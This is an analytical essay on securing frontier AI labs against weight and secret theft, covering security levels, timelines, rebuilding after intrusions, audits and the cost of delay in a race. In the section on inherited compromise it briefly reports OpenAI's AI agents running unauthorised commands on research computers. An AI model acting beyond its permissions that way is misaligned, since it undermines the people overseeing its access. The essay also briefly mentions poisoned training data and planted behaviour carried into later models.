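At ISL3, a lab labels its documents by sensitivity and restricts what people can copy to the clipboard or capture from the screen. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect staff to notice the inconvenience, but they say defence contractors and other regulated companies already work this way.

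ISL4 is a much bigger step. The operating system enforces the boundaries between compartments, so even an administrator in one can't open files in another. The lab may plant false details in documents to trace leaks. It also requires staff to take holidays and change duties, because whoever takes over the job may discover an insider's scheme. It reviews what employees publish and post on social media.

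At ISL5, the lab follows its rules even when an exception would bring a system back up. The ban on one person working in two top compartments is particularly awkward for AI research, because good ideas often come from combining results in different areas. Someone who knew the best training method and the best chip design might see how to improve both, but the ban prevents anyone from having that combined knowledge.

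Rules for protecting algorithmic secrets restrict daily work more than rules for protecting weights, because they have to cover people as well as files. The weights could stay safe while 200 employees attended a conference, but if those employees all know a secret technique, the lab has to consider their phones, their travel and what they say at dinner.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted specialists who disagreed about the physical measures. Some with backgrounds in ordinary cybersecurity doubted that soundproofing and shielding were worth the money, while most from intelligence agencies considered them essential against states. The intelligence specialists have probably seen more of what states can do with a microphone or an antenna, so their view deserves more weight for ISL4 and above. Their view is less useful for judging whether a particular secret is worth the expense, which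 the experts also disagreed about.

Some measures for protecting secrets also take a long time to put in place. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues advise any organisation that might need ISL3 or higher within several years to start preparing its buildings, staff screening and supplier checks now. At ISL5, construction and official approval can take years, and the lab would also need separate suppliers for different compartments.

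### How long it takes

The published estimates range from six months to several years, but they start from different points and assume different amounts of help.

| Source | Estimate | Main assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| RAND's 2024 report | Several years of further investment for SL5 | Labs still have to develop some of the hardware and get help from security agencies |
| Jeffrey Ladish's 2024 talk | Labs not on track to secure their weights | Labs continue much as they were in 2024 |
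| Dean's forecast for AI 2027 | About 12 months from level 3 to level 5 | The US government makes it a top priority and helps |
| Anthropic, May 2026 | Sceptical that isolated networks are feasible within one to two years | The lab keeps working while it changes its systems |
| SL5 Task Force | Ready by 2028 or 2029, then six months to reach SL5 | Labs start the slow items now and finish them before they need SL5 |

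Much of the disagreement disappears if we look at which job takes longest. When several jobs run side by side, the project finishes only when the slowest one does. Planners call the chain of jobs that sets the finishing date the critical path. For a lab that starts everything on the same day, the total time is

longest preparation job + time to move in and test.

The following durations are made up to show how this works.

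| Job | Ordinary effort | Emergency with government help | Slow items already finished |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isolated network and approved software | 12 months | 6 months | Done |
| Shielded building | 24 months | 6 months, by adapting a government site | Done |
| Staff vetting | 12 months | 4 months | Done |
| Supplier checks | 18 months | 6 months | Done |
| Secure accelerators | 36 months | None; the lab uses existing chips | Done |
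| Moving in and testing | 6 months | 6 months | 6 months |
| Total | 42 months | 12 months | 6 months |

With ordinary effort, the chips determine when the project finishes. It would still take 42 months if the lab doubled its construction budget and finished the building in 12 months instead of 24. The lab could also wait two years to begin vetting staff without delaying the project. But each month it waits to talk to chip makers delays the finish by a month. A lab that started in December 2026 would finish in June 2030, after the Task Force's target date. One that had started when the draft came out in March 2026 would finish in September 2029.

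The 12-month total depends on the government providing a suitable building and the lab accepting chips without the new security features. The lab could compensate for the weaker chips with more guards and stricter rules about who touches the servers, but it would not meet the SL5 draft. Someone who thinks a year is enough probably believes that governments can lend most of what a lab needs and that physical protection can make up for weaker chips. Someone who considers the new chips essential will expect it to take several years, because a government can speed up vetting by lending investigators but can't make a chip design finish three years early.

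The Task Force's six months is compatible with both longer totals because it only counts time after the slow work is done. AI that writes software faster won't help much with the rest, since software isn't the slowest job in any of the columns.

Anthropic's experience gives some idea of how this goes in practice. By October 2026, five months after expressing doubts about isolated networks, it had built a prototype of its main working systems under extreme security rules, which it mostly used to measure how much the rules would slow people down. It had also listed the controls it would need, started putting them into its real systems and planned to run some models in isolated environments soon. But it said it had not focused on bringing physical security up to the same level. In the table's terms, it had made good progress on the network but much less on the building. It has since added goals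 for the physical security of data centres because it now plans to build its own.

On 30 November Anthropic delayed its next model by six weeks, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the delay could be extended if security progress was unsatisfactory by January (Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). Six weeks is enough time to remove unnecessary access to the weights or close known gaps in monitoring, but far too little to finish any of the long-lead items. Whether a lab can delay for longer depends on its competitors. All these timetables hold only if no intruder is already inside.

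### Could anything stop a top-priority state operation?

A lab may never be able to keep out the most capable states. RAND's fifth class of attacker has techniques years ahead of what is publicly known, and organisations practised at keeping secrets have failed to stop much less capable attackers. One employee stole the CIA's hacking tools, and Soviet spies got into Los Alamos despite wartime security.

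Defenders also have to protect every route, because an attacker needs only one. RAND's 2024 report lists 38 routes to model weights. If an attacker tried all of them, and each had an independent 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one worked would be 32%.

Thiergart and colleagues, who write the standards, are as guarded as RAND about what SL5 could stop, and they list several unsolved problems. Nobody has publicly shown a working AI lab at SL5, so there is no test to settle the question.

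The 38-route calculation makes the defender's position look worse than it is. As Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out, each route is a single technique, and a real operation usually combines several. A spy who gets a job at the lab still has to get into the enclave, win over a second custodian and move the file past the outbound limit. If an attack must pass four independent barriers and has a 50% chance at each, it succeeds about 6% of the time. But a rich attacker will look for a flaw that defeats several barriers at once, which is why the SL5 draft requires encryption devices from different makers.

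Security can also be worth having even if it can't stop every attack. In RAND's scale, the attacker's budget rises from $10 million for a state's standard operation to $1 billion for a top-priority one. A state that can steal a model for $10 million may steal from several labs, and do it again with each new model. If each theft costs $1 billion, it has to choose which models to steal, and many won't be worth the price. The higher cost also makes theft easier to deter, because a smaller threat is enough.

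Delaying a theft is useful even if the lab can't prevent it. If a lab's defences make the theft of a released model take a year longer, free models will probably have caught up by the time the thief has the weights. A longer operation also gives the lab and intelligence agencies more chances to notice it.

This reply is least convincing in the highest-stakes cases. A government that believes advanced AI will decide the balance of power might gladly pay $1 billion for the right model, and a model that can help make a biological weapon may still be dangerous after a year's delay. In those cases, a lab would need a lasting arrangement under which even a leading state would probably fail to steal the weights, which we might call a secure weights regime. The SL5 draft is a serious attempt to design one. I expect it would make theft much harder, but nobody yet knows whether it would be enough.

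A limit on outbound data doesn't delay the theft of algorithmic secrets that leak in conversation. A lab can make these secrets harder to steal by telling fewer people and vetting them carefully, so that a spy agency has to spend years getting close to one of them.

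## How can a lab secure itself if intruders may already be inside?

A lab that may already have intruders should build a small new network beside the old one, bring as little as possible into it, and reserve its strongest protection for the next model. If the lab moved everything across at once, the intruders would probably come too. Even a new network starts with code, hardware, passwords and staff from the old one, and any of these may already be compromised. We call this problem inherited compromise.

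An intruder seems to have entered Microsoft's network through a company it bought. In April 2020, Microsoft completed its purchase of Affirmed Networks, a 5G technology company. Microsoft told the Cyber Safety Review Board that hackers had probably taken over an Affirmed engineer's computer before the purchase. The same group later used Microsoft's stolen signing key. Microsoft gave the engineer a company login, which the engineer used on the same computer. The hackers copied the resulting login token and used it to enter Microsoft's network as that engineer. They had access between April and August 2021 and looked for documents about how Microsoft manages logins.

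The Board advises large companies to check any business they buy for intruders, because smaller companies often have weaker security. A lab that moves to a secure network should also check its old network for intruders. In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents ran unauthorised commands on its research computers, so a lab has to count AI agents as insiders too.

### What a lab can replace, inspect or vet again

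Keys, passwords and accounts are the easiest things to replace, but the order matters. If a lab creates new keys on a computer that an intruder controls, the intruder gets the new keys. The lab should therefore start with clean machines, then create new accounts on them, and only then issue new keys.

Replacing keys regularly also limits the damage from thefts that nobody notices. Microsoft had meant to retire the stolen key in March 2021. But staff replaced keys of this type by hand, and the company stopped replacing them altogether that year after the process led to a major outage. It also had no alert for old keys. The Cyber Safety Review Board concluded that the stolen key would not have worked in 2023 if Microsoft had kept replacing its keys. The Board recommends replacing keys automatically, for example every month, so that even an undetected thief would lose access within about a month.

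A lab should also remove accounts with too much access. Hackers broke into Akamai, an internet services company, in the same 2009 campaign that hit Google, and took over an administrator's account that could enter any system. *9 Years After* (Ellis, 2019) describes how Akamai began its recovery by replacing such accounts with ones that had narrower access, so that an intruder would need to exploit several mistakes instead of one.

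A lab can buy new computers instead of trying to clean old ones. After the 2009 attack, Google went further and largely gave up Windows, requiring staff to make a business case for using a Windows PC, according to iTnews' *Google's plan to kill the corporate network*. But even a new computer may contain tampered parts or firmware, the built-in software that starts before the operating system. Reinstalling the operating system usually leaves the firmware unchanged, so the lab has to inspect it separately.

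The lab also has to move most of its code to the new network, because rewriting a whole training system would take far too long. It can limit the move to code that the new network needs, review that code, and rebuild the programs from it on clean machines. Rebuilding matters because an intruder may have altered the compiled programs without changing the source code.

AI can help with the review. Microsoft's *Securing our future* (2026) describes a group of AI agents that examines a service's code, accounts and network settings together. Microsoft's engineers confirmed more than 90% of the weaknesses the agents reported. This means the system raises few false alarms, but the figure doesn't show how many weaknesses it misses. Suppose an intruder has hidden five flaws and a review has an 80% chance of finding each one. The chance of finding all five is 0.8⁵, or 33%, so the lab would probably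 carry at least one into its new network.

Training data is even harder to inspect, since nobody has a reliable way to spot text that a skilled attacker has designed to corrupt a model. If a lab stored a hash of each dataset at the time of collection, it can at least check whether anyone has changed the data since. The hash doesn't help if the data was poisoned before the lab collected it.

The lab can't replace most of its people, because they know how everything works, but it can choose carefully who goes first. The screening method from the earlier example, which caught 80% of leakers and wrongly flagged 5% of honest staff, is good enough for this. If 0.5% of 200 candidates are leakers and the lab picks 20 at random, the group has about a 10% chance of including a leaker. If the lab picks 20 from those the screening didn't flag, the chance falls to about 2%. The screening would keep about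 ten honest people out of the first group, which is much easier to justify than firing them on the same evidence.

The lab also has to assume an intruder may be reading its plans. Google advises recovery teams to keep their tools out of the attacker's reach, starting with notecards if necessary. A lab that planned its new network in its ordinary chat system might reveal to the intruder which accounts it was about to close.

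### Should the lab move its current model or protect the next one?

A lab with a new weight enclave is usually better off reserving it for a new model, trained there from the start, than moving its existing weights inside. Those weights may already have been stolen, and moving them doesn't affect any copy a thief has.

Consider a lab with two successive models and these dates:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
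| 1 September 2026 | The lab finishes training model A on its old network |
| 1 December 2026 | It starts building an enclave, well short of SL5 |
| 1 February 2027 | It releases model A |
| 1 June 2027 | The enclave opens, and training of model B begins inside it |
| 1 October 2027 | The lab finishes training model B |

Suppose a thief has a 4% chance each month of copying a model on the old network, and a 0.5% chance of copying one in the enclave. Both rates are made up. By the time the enclave opens, model A has spent nine months on the old network, so the chance that the thief has already copied it is 1 − 0.96⁹, or about 31%.

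If free models take three to eight months to match model A after its release, they should do so by October 2027 at the latest. The chance of theft rises to 41% if model A stays on the old network until then, but stays at about 32% if the lab moves it into the enclave in June. Customers can't reach an isolated network, however, so any copy that serves them has to stay outside. To get the lower risk, the lab would have to stop selling model A for four months, which few companies would do.

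The enclave reduces the risk of theft much more for model B. Four months of training would carry a 15% chance of theft on the old network, compared with 2% in the enclave. But if model B was ready to start training in February, waiting for the enclave delays it by four months while rivals keep working.

Inherited compromise can greatly increase this risk. If there is a 10% chance that the lab has brought in an intruder who can copy model B, the total risk rises from 2% to about 12%, and most of the advantage over the old network is lost. The lab might do better to spend an extra month checking what it brings in than to lower the 0.5% rate further.

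How independent model B is of model A depends on how the lab trains it. If the lab builds B by training A further, a thief who has A already has part of the work that went into B, and someone who tampered with A might have planted behaviour that survives in B. A lab that wants B to be independent of A should start from new random weights and screen any training data that A generated.

Moving an existing model makes more sense if the lab hasn't released it, because the lab loses no customers and the model may still be well ahead of any freely available model. A model that could help someone make a biological weapon is also worth moving late, because it stays dangerous long after better models appear. The lab should still close easy routes to the weights of a model it treats as possibly lost, since a 31% chance that someone has a copy would still leave a 69% chance that nobody does.

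### Protecting future discoveries

The lab has even less choice with algorithmic secrets, because it can't make intruders forget a method they have learned. Strong protection therefore works best for discoveries the lab hasn't made yet.

In the example, the lab could assume that rivals may know any method that circulated widely before 1 June 2027, and share each major discovery after that date with only a few vetted people inside the new network. At the same 0.5% rate, an old method that 200 people knew has a 63% chance of having reached a leaker. For a new method known only to the 20 people chosen after screening, the chance is about 2%.

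Model B would still use many of the old methods, so a rival that had stolen them could build something similar. The lab would regain its lead in methods only as it made new discoveries.

The lab should start protecting new discoveries before the enclave opens. A small team could start work within weeks, using a few new laptops in a locked room, with no access to the company's chat system. This setup wouldn't stop a determined state, but it would keep the team's discoveries out of documents that hundreds of people can read.

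Old secrets still deserve some protection, because a thief may have only part of a method, or may know that the lab uses it without knowing the settings that make it work. The lab has to judge which old methods are worth protecting, since restricting every document would slow its researchers and mostly protect things that rivals already know.

### How four organisations rebuilt

No AI lab has publicly completed a move like this, but four other organisations have tried to rebuild after a breach or suspected breach. Three kept working while they rebuilt, while the fourth, Los Alamos, stopped most of its work.

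| Organisation | What prompted the work | Time | Known cost | Later result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | The 2009 intrusion | Many years | Not public | The restricted network became the default |
| NSA | Snowden's leak in 2013 | Two years planned | Not public | Auditors found three of seven measures ineffective in 2016 |
| Microsoft | The stolen key and other attacks | Since November 2023, still going | 34,000 engineers' work for 11 months by April 2025 | Three objectives had reached their target by July 2026 |
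| Los Alamos | Two missing disks and safety incidents in 2004 | Over 10 months | $121 million to $370 million | The disks had never existed |

#### Google

Google's staff could once reach many internal services just by being on the office network, and so could an intruder who got onto it. Google began rethinking this arrangement after the 2009 attack, according to *BeyondCorp: A New Approach to Enterprise Security*. Google (2019) recalls that by 2011 it was clear the old model was a problem.

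Google built a new network in its final form, instead of restricting the old network one application at a time, and then moved computers onto it. The new network allowed access to servers only through gateways that checked the user and the device. *Migrating to BeyondCorp* (Peck, Beyer and colleagues, 2017) is useful for an AI lab because it explains how Google did this without stopping work.

Google installed software on employees' computers that recorded which connections the new network would block. If a computer made no such connections, Google could move it to the new network automatically. Otherwise, engineers first fixed or replaced the applications making them. They allowed temporary exceptions for essential services only if their owners had a concrete plan to comply. Recording the traffic also revealed unexpected and unauthorised connections on the old network, which a lab looking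 for intruders would want to find.

Google took years to deploy the system that admits devices to its network, and several more before it could assign access from an inventory of its devices. Once web applications were behind the gateway and the migration was automatic, more than half of Google's computers moved within a year. Peck and colleagues roughly estimate that the productivity gains easily outweighed the costs, because staff no longer needed special connections to work remotely.

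They were describing their own project, and an AI lab shouldn't expect the same gains. Google made internal applications easier to reach from outside the office, while a weight enclave cuts them off. Google's method of moving people transfers better than its design. Akamai drew a different lesson from the same attack. It tried the same standard for admitting devices to its network, but Ellis later called it "the wrong path". Nine years after the attack, Akamai was still changing its systems.

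#### The NSA

Edward Snowden, a contractor at the National Security Agency, took about 1.5 million classified and sensitive documents between August 2012 and May 2013. The agency responded with 40 measures to restrict and monitor insiders. Its director wanted all of them finished by June 2015, but that month the agency told Congress it had completed 34.

The Department of Defense Office of Inspector General then checked seven of the measures that seemed most important for controlling powerful accounts (*NSA Should Take Additional Steps in Its Privileged Access-Related Secure-the-Net Initiatives*, 2016). The auditors judged two effective, two partly in place and three ineffective. FCW's *Watchdog* (2017) summarises the same result more favourably, as four measures implemented or partly implemented.

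One of the NSA's measures was meant to reduce the number of people who could move data on removable drives. The agency didn't know how many people had this access, because it had kept the list by hand and the file had become corrupted. It made everyone reapply, compared the number of applications with an earlier guess, and declared the reduction complete. Over the next year, the number of people with access rose. The Department of Defense Office of Inspector General also found unlocked server racks at three of the four sites its auditors visited, even though another measure included locking them.

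The NSA replied that it had needed to act quickly and that nobody can eliminate all risk from insiders. Both points are fair, but it didn't assess the risks to its systems until April 2016, nearly three years after it started. In July 2018 Sophos reported that another audit had found the two-person rule for data centres and equipment rooms was still not properly in place.

The seven measures show that a list of completed tasks is poor evidence of security, even when the organisation has expert staff and strong reasons to improve. They weren't a random sample, so we can't use them to estimate how many of the other 33 worked. An AI lab planning to cut access to its weights should first count who has access.

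#### Microsoft

Microsoft announced its Secure Future Initiative in November 2023, a few months after the State Department noticed hackers in its email. Microsoft's *Securing our future* (2025) puts the work so far at the equivalent of 34,000 engineers working full-time for 11 months. If an engineer costs $200,000 a year, that would be more than $6 billion.

By April 2025 Microsoft had moved its signing keys into special hardware, removed 6.3 million unneeded customer and test environments, and set a two-year minimum for keeping security logs, though engineering teams were still adopting that minimum. Five of its 28 objectives were close to completion. By July 2026 three objectives had reached their target, three were close and twelve had made significant progress, according to Microsoft's *July 2026 SFI progress report* (2026). Microsoft had also removed 1.4 million unused applications by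 then. This work is tedious but worth doing, because an intruder can hide in an old application that nobody remembers.

All of these figures come from Microsoft, and counting finished tasks has the same weakness as it did at the NSA. The programme also had an early setback in January 2024, when Microsoft disclosed that a different group, which the US government links to Russian intelligence, had read senior corporate email accounts. Microsoft later admitted that the group had also reached some of its source code and internal systems. The Cyber Safety Review Board took this as a sign that Microsoft had not yet given security enough priority, although the new programme had had only two months to work.

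Microsoft also had to rebuild without knowing how the hackers got its key, so it could only protect against the routes it suspected. Having to cover multiple routes probably explains part of the rebuild's enormous cost. A lab that suspects theft but has no logs would likewise have to fix many possible weaknesses instead of one known weakness.

An AI lab has far fewer systems than Microsoft, so it could move faster. But it also has fewer engineers to spare, which is another reason to start with a small enclave instead of securing the whole company at once.

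#### Los Alamos

On 7 July 2004, staff at Los Alamos, the nuclear weapons laboratory, reported two classified computer disks missing. A week later, a laser partly blinded a student. On 16 July, the director suspended nearly all work, citing a year of safety and security incidents.

GAO's *Stand-Down Of Los Alamos National Laboratory* (2005), an investigation by the audit office of the US Congress, describes how the laboratory divided its work into 384 activities and sorted them by risk. Office work and other low-risk activities had all resumed by 18 August 2004. Most of the riskiest activities, including those involving classified disks, restarted between October and February. The last restrictions ended on 27 May 2005.

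Nobody had lost the disks. Staff had recorded bar codes for two disks that they never created, according to CBS News' *'Missing' Nuke Disks Never Existed*, and a separate FBI investigation supported this finding. The laboratory estimated that the whole shutdown cost $121 million, and the government agency responsible for the laboratory gave an upper limit of $370 million. GAO considered neither figure accurate because the laboratory hadn't recorded how much time its staff spent on the shutdown. Physics Today's *Missing magazines highlight staff distrust of Los Alamos management* reports that more than a dozen employees were suspended or fired.

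The shutdown did improve security. The laboratory destroyed about 15,000 disks and drives and moved the remaining 20,000 into 20 guarded vaults. It identified more than 3,400 safety and security concerns. Almost all its major programmes had caught up by the end of September 2005, though some had less time to deal with surprises. One warhead programme entered production three months late but was still expected to meet its 2007 deadline.

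A lab that moves weights between sites on encrypted disks could face the same kind of scare. It needs a reliable inventory of how many copies of each model exist, where they are and who made them, so that a missing disk is strong evidence of a problem. Otherwise, the lab may shut down its research over a clerical mistake or dismiss a real theft as a clerical mistake. The order in which Los Alamos restarted is also worth copying, since a lab that suspects an intruder near its weights may not need to stop payroll work.

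### What outsiders can verify

Customers and governments may reasonably want more than a lab's own list of completed tasks. They can ask for a red-team test, in which hired specialists try to break in, or an audit, in which reviewers compare the lab's rules with its practice. An embedded assessor does similar work from inside the lab over a longer period.

A successful test break-in proves that a weakness exists, but a failed one is much weaker evidence that the lab is secure. If a lab has a serious hole and each test has a 25% chance of finding it, four independent tests would all miss it 32% of the time. A state may also have far more money, patience and secret techniques than the testers, so a lab can pass every test it buys and still fail against a state's top-priority operation.

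Gekker and colleagues say the field still needs specifications for testing defenses against the most capable attackers. The experts they consulted ranked this second for cost-effectiveness, and ranked audit protocols for AI companies seventh in importance. Several of the authors work for Irregular, which sells these services and, they disclose, could benefit from the recommendations. The need still seems real, because a red team's failure to get in means little unless people know what the team was allowed to try.

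Audits can find problems that a break-in test would miss. The NSA's auditors asked how many privileged users the agency had before and after it supposedly reduced them, and the agency couldn't produce the numbers. At an AI lab, auditors could ask for a list of everyone who can read the weights, pick names from it, and check why each person needs access. They could also try the locks on the server racks.

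An audit, however, shows the lab only on particular days, and staff may tidy up beforehand. Microsoft concluded from its own rebuilding that security foundations last only if a company checks them continuously. An embedded assessor is better placed to do that, because someone who stays for months can see how often managers grant exceptions and whether staff still follow the two-person rule in a busy week before a release. But assessors depend on the lab for access, and the lab may want to keep some findings confidential. Each assessor is also another insider whom a spy agency could recruit, so the lab has to vet them as carefully as its own staff.

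Governments could check which security practices AI labs follow and publish the results, which would help outsiders compare the labs. The Cyber Safety Review Board recommended that CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, do this each year for the big cloud providers and name any company that refused to answer. The published results for AI labs should leave out details that could help an attacker.

These checks can't rule out an earlier theft. An auditor might confirm in June 2027 that the security of a lab's enclave is excellent, even though a thief has had model A since October 2026.

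For each of 46 theories about how its key was stolen, Microsoft had a team try to prove three things: that the theft had happened that way, that it could no longer happen that way, and that Microsoft would notice if someone tried it today. Microsoft never proved how the theft happened because it no longer had the logs, but a company can make progress on the last two by fixing and testing its current systems.

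## Can a lab afford to secure itself during a race?

A lab with a lead of several months can justify giving up some weeks for security if theft is fairly likely. A lab that is barely ahead, or that faces little risk of theft, may lose more by slowing down than it gains. But a lab that considers only its own lead ignores most of the people a theft would hurt, so it will tend to do too little about security.

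### Who pays and who benefits

For the biggest labs, money is probably the smallest obstacle to securing themselves. Anthropic raised $81 billion when it went public in November 2026, according to *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026). That is more than 13 times our rough estimate of what the first 11 months of Microsoft's rebuilding programme cost, and Microsoft has far more systems to protect.

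Slower research is a bigger problem. In his early 2025 essay *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer*, Miles Brundage, who used to lead policy research at OpenAI, describes two ways that security can slow research. Limiting who can use the weights makes it harder for some employees to contribute. And when a lab divides up its information, fewer people see each research problem, so the person who could have solved it may never hear of it.

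If rivals keep their speed, a lab whose research runs 10% slower loses a tenth of a month of its lead every month. A seven-month lead would then last almost six years, or 14 months if research ran 50% slower. Brundage considers a 50% slowdown untenable for a company, but says most individual security measures slow research much less. Labs therefore add them gradually, which he expected to be too slow to stop the most capable states.

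The lab may also lose recruits, because researchers who dislike the rules can join a competitor. Many of the people American labs depend on aren't US citizens, so a lab can't simply require everyone to hold a security clearance. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, describes the opposite effect from responsible practices in general. He writes that many recruits chose Anthropic because of some such practice, and that other companies became more interested in the practice once a few recruits had given them that reason. This is plausible for a published safety policy, but less so for a ban on phones in the office, which staff have to live with every day.

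The benefits of a lab's security go largely to people outside the lab. If a thief uses a stolen model to attack hospitals, the hospitals and their patients suffer most of the damage. The lab might not even be embarrassed, because the public may never hear about the theft.

### Two arguments for locking down

Brundage half-jokingly uses "security doomer" for someone who thinks labs can't protect AI from the best state attackers, or that trying would slow research too much to be worthwhile. He considers this view reasonable because such attackers can spend enormous sums. The Stuxnet operation, which sabotaged Iran's uranium enrichment plant, reportedly cost around a billion dollars.

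Brundage's answer is for labs to protect less, reserving the strictest protection for the few models that need it. He wants stealing a model to cost much more than building an equivalent one. Like Nevo, he points out that almost nobody needs direct access to the weights, so a lab can share a model's answers without sharing the file. Companies already do something similar with the private keys that underpin secure websites. These keys would be worth billions to a thief, yet billions of people benefit from them every day without having access to them.

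Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made a more urgent case in *Situational Awareness* in 2024. He called lab security a tragedy of the commons, because a 10% slowdown might hurt one lab against its competitors even though the United States would be better off if every lab accepted it. He argued that keeping a lead while working at 90% speed is clearly better than having no lead because a rival has stolen everything.

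Aschenbrenner also thought labs would save time overall by starting early. He expected the government to demand extreme security eventually, and a lab that had done nothing by then would face a much more painful change than one that had tightened its rules step by step. This argument is convincing for measures that take a long time to put in place. A lab can commission a building or negotiate with a chip maker while its researchers carry on as before, so starting early mostly costs money. If it waits, its researchers may have to stop work until the building is ready.

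His comparison of 90% with nothing is less convincing. It assumes that a rival gets everything instantly and can use it, but a thief with too few chips can't make full use of what it steals. The slowdown could also be much greater than 10% at the level of security he wanted, which included airgapped data centres and secure rooms for all research staff.

The two disagree most about algorithmic secrets. Brundage suspects that protecting a large share of them would cost too much, because they pass so easily from person to person. Aschenbrenner wanted labs to protect them before protecting the weights, because the methods for future models already existed in people's heads and chat messages. He pointed to trading firms that keep their edge even though an employee could give it away in an hour's conversation, and guessed that only dozens of people at a lab need to know the key details of any one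 breakthrough.

Brundage's view seems right for methods that hundreds of people already know, but Aschenbrenner's seems to fit a new discovery better. If each person has a 0.5% chance of being a leaker, as we have been assuming, a secret shared with 30 people has about a 14% chance of reaching one, compared with about 63% if it is shared with 200. A lab can keep a few discoveries within groups of about 30 without reorganising the whole company.

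### A simple model of lead and delay

We can compare the cost of delay with the benefit of security using four numbers. The lab is *L* months ahead of the rival that might rob it. Securing its model would delay it by *d* months and lower the chance of theft from *p* to *q*. If a theft wipes out the whole lead, the lab can expect to keep

(1 − *p*)*L* months without the extra security, and (1 − *q*)(*L* − *d*) months with it.

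Suppose a lab is seven months ahead and can lower its risk of theft to 10% by accepting a two-month delay. With the extra security, its expected lead is 0.9 × 5, or 4.5 months. If the risk without it is 50%, the lab would expect to keep only 3.5 months, so it should accept the delay. If the risk is 20%, it would expect to keep 5.6 months and is better off skipping the delay. The two choices are equally good at a risk of about 36%.

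Rearranging the formula gives the longest delay worth accepting:

*L*(*p* − *q*) / (1 − *q*).

| Lead over the possible thief | Risk falls from 20% to 10% | From 50% to 10% | From 80% to 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 10 days | 6 weeks | 10 weeks |
| 7 months | 3 weeks | 3 months | 5 months |
| 12 months | 6 weeks | 5 months | 9 months |

A lab far ahead can therefore take on much more security than one that is barely ahead. But the lab doesn't know *p*, and it can infer little about the most capable attackers from finding no sign of a past theft. Two managers who agree about everything else could reach opposite decisions if one puts the risk at 20% and the other at 50%.

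The delay *d* in the formula is research time lost, which can be much shorter than the time needed to build the defences. A shielded building might take two years to finish, but if researchers keep working in the old one until then, *d* includes only the time lost to moving and to slower work afterwards.

The calculation so far counts the benefit of security for only one AI model, though most of the security would protect later models too. Suppose each of three successive models has a 20% risk of theft without the extra security and a 10% risk with it, and any theft would wipe out the lab's lead. The chance of getting through all three without a theft is 51% without the extra security and 73% with it. The lab then expects to keep about 3.6 months of its lead either way, so the two options are tied, whereas carrying on was clearly better when only one model was counted.

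It also leaves out harm to everyone else. If a theft harmed other people as much as losing *E* months of lead would harm the lab, then in the 20% case, securing the model would reduce the lab's expected lead by 1.1 months and the expected harm to others by a tenth of *E*. Once *E* is above 11 months, society would want the lab to secure its model, even though the lab would do better by carrying on. *E* could be far higher for a model that could help someone make a biological weapon. People outside the lab may also not care whether this company stays ahead.

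A month of lead is worth more when AI progress is faster. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reports that the evaluation group METR estimated Anthropic is now making progress about twice as fast as it did historically, and that anything from 1.3 to 3 times as fast would be unsurprising. At twice the old rate, a six-week delay loses as much progress as a twelve-week delay once did. Faster progress also makes theft more damaging, because the thief gains more from each month of access.

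The formula covers only one rival, but a real lab usually has rivals of at least two kinds. Amodei says that leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. Suppose a lab leads another American company by three months and a Chinese company by nine, and that only the Chinese company would get the weights if they were stolen. A two-month delay that lowers the risk of theft from 50% to 10% raises the lab's expected lead over the Chinese company from 4.5 to 6.3 months, but cuts its lead over the American company from three months to one. The lab's sales team will probably care most about the lead over the American company.

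### What six weeks cost Anthropic

In November 2026, Anthropic announced that it had delayed its next model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as explaining that the company had decided its next generation of models needed stronger security and better alignment than it had at the time. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay, and called six weeks "very substantial" in such a close race.

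The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the AI 2027 scenario, thinks Anthropic's pretraining delay makes little difference to the pace of AI. Its model's median estimate is that the delay pushes back dangerous capabilities by two to three days, though Lifland (2026) says in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* that this is probably slightly too low. Anthropic is continuing its smaller-scale research during the delay, and Amodei expects this research to recover "some (but far from all)" of the lost time, according to a footnote quoted in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026).

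Amodei and the AI Futures Project may both be right, because Amodei is mainly concerned with how much of a lead Anthropic gives up in a close race, while the forecasters estimate when AI reaches dangerous levels of ability. A lab can start its big training run six weeks late and lose only a few days of progress if its researchers spend those weeks finding better methods.

Whether security is worth a delay depends heavily on how far the delay sets the lab back. Suppose a lab has a seven-month lead and a 50% risk of theft. If the delay sets it back six weeks, security has to reduce the risk to about 38% to be worth it. If the delay sets it back only three days, reducing the risk to 49% is enough. The forecasters are disappointed that the delay does so little to slow AI down, but this also means a lab can make time for security without losing much of its lead.

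Anthropic also made sacrifices that the two-to-three-day estimate leaves out. According to *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026), it had already moved dozens of technical staff from the teams that build its models to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, and it is now moving more than 100 others, including several senior leaders. It paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. Johnson reports that it also limited its own staff's use of one frontier model while it strengthened monitoring. These measures address more than theft, so we can't attribute all of these sacrifices to security.

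Investors didn't seem to mind. Nolan reports that Anthropic's shares rose by roughly 7% when the market opened after the announcement. One morning's trading is weak evidence, especially for a company that had been public for less than two weeks and was the subject of rumours about a breakthrough in breaking encryption. Still, the rise suggests that a short delay won't frighten investors away, though they might react differently to one that lasted a year.

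Outsiders can't easily check how much Anthropic gave up by pausing. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post wondered whether the company had just finished pretraining some models and would have spent those weeks on later stages of training anyway. Another replied that an employee would probably expose a fake pause. An outside assessor could settle the question by comparing the lab's earlier training schedule with how it used its chips during the pause.

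### Why Anthropic dropped its promise to pause

In September 2023, Anthropic introduced its Responsible Scaling Policy, which included a commitment to stop training more capable models if its safeguards fell behind (Anthropic, 2023). In the third version, from February 2026, nine months before the delay, Anthropic no longer promised to stop if its competitors kept going.

Anthropic argued that a pause by one careful company could make the world less safe, because the companies with the weakest safeguards would then set the pace. Amodei still takes this view. In the November essay, he calls a general pause in AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", but adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely.

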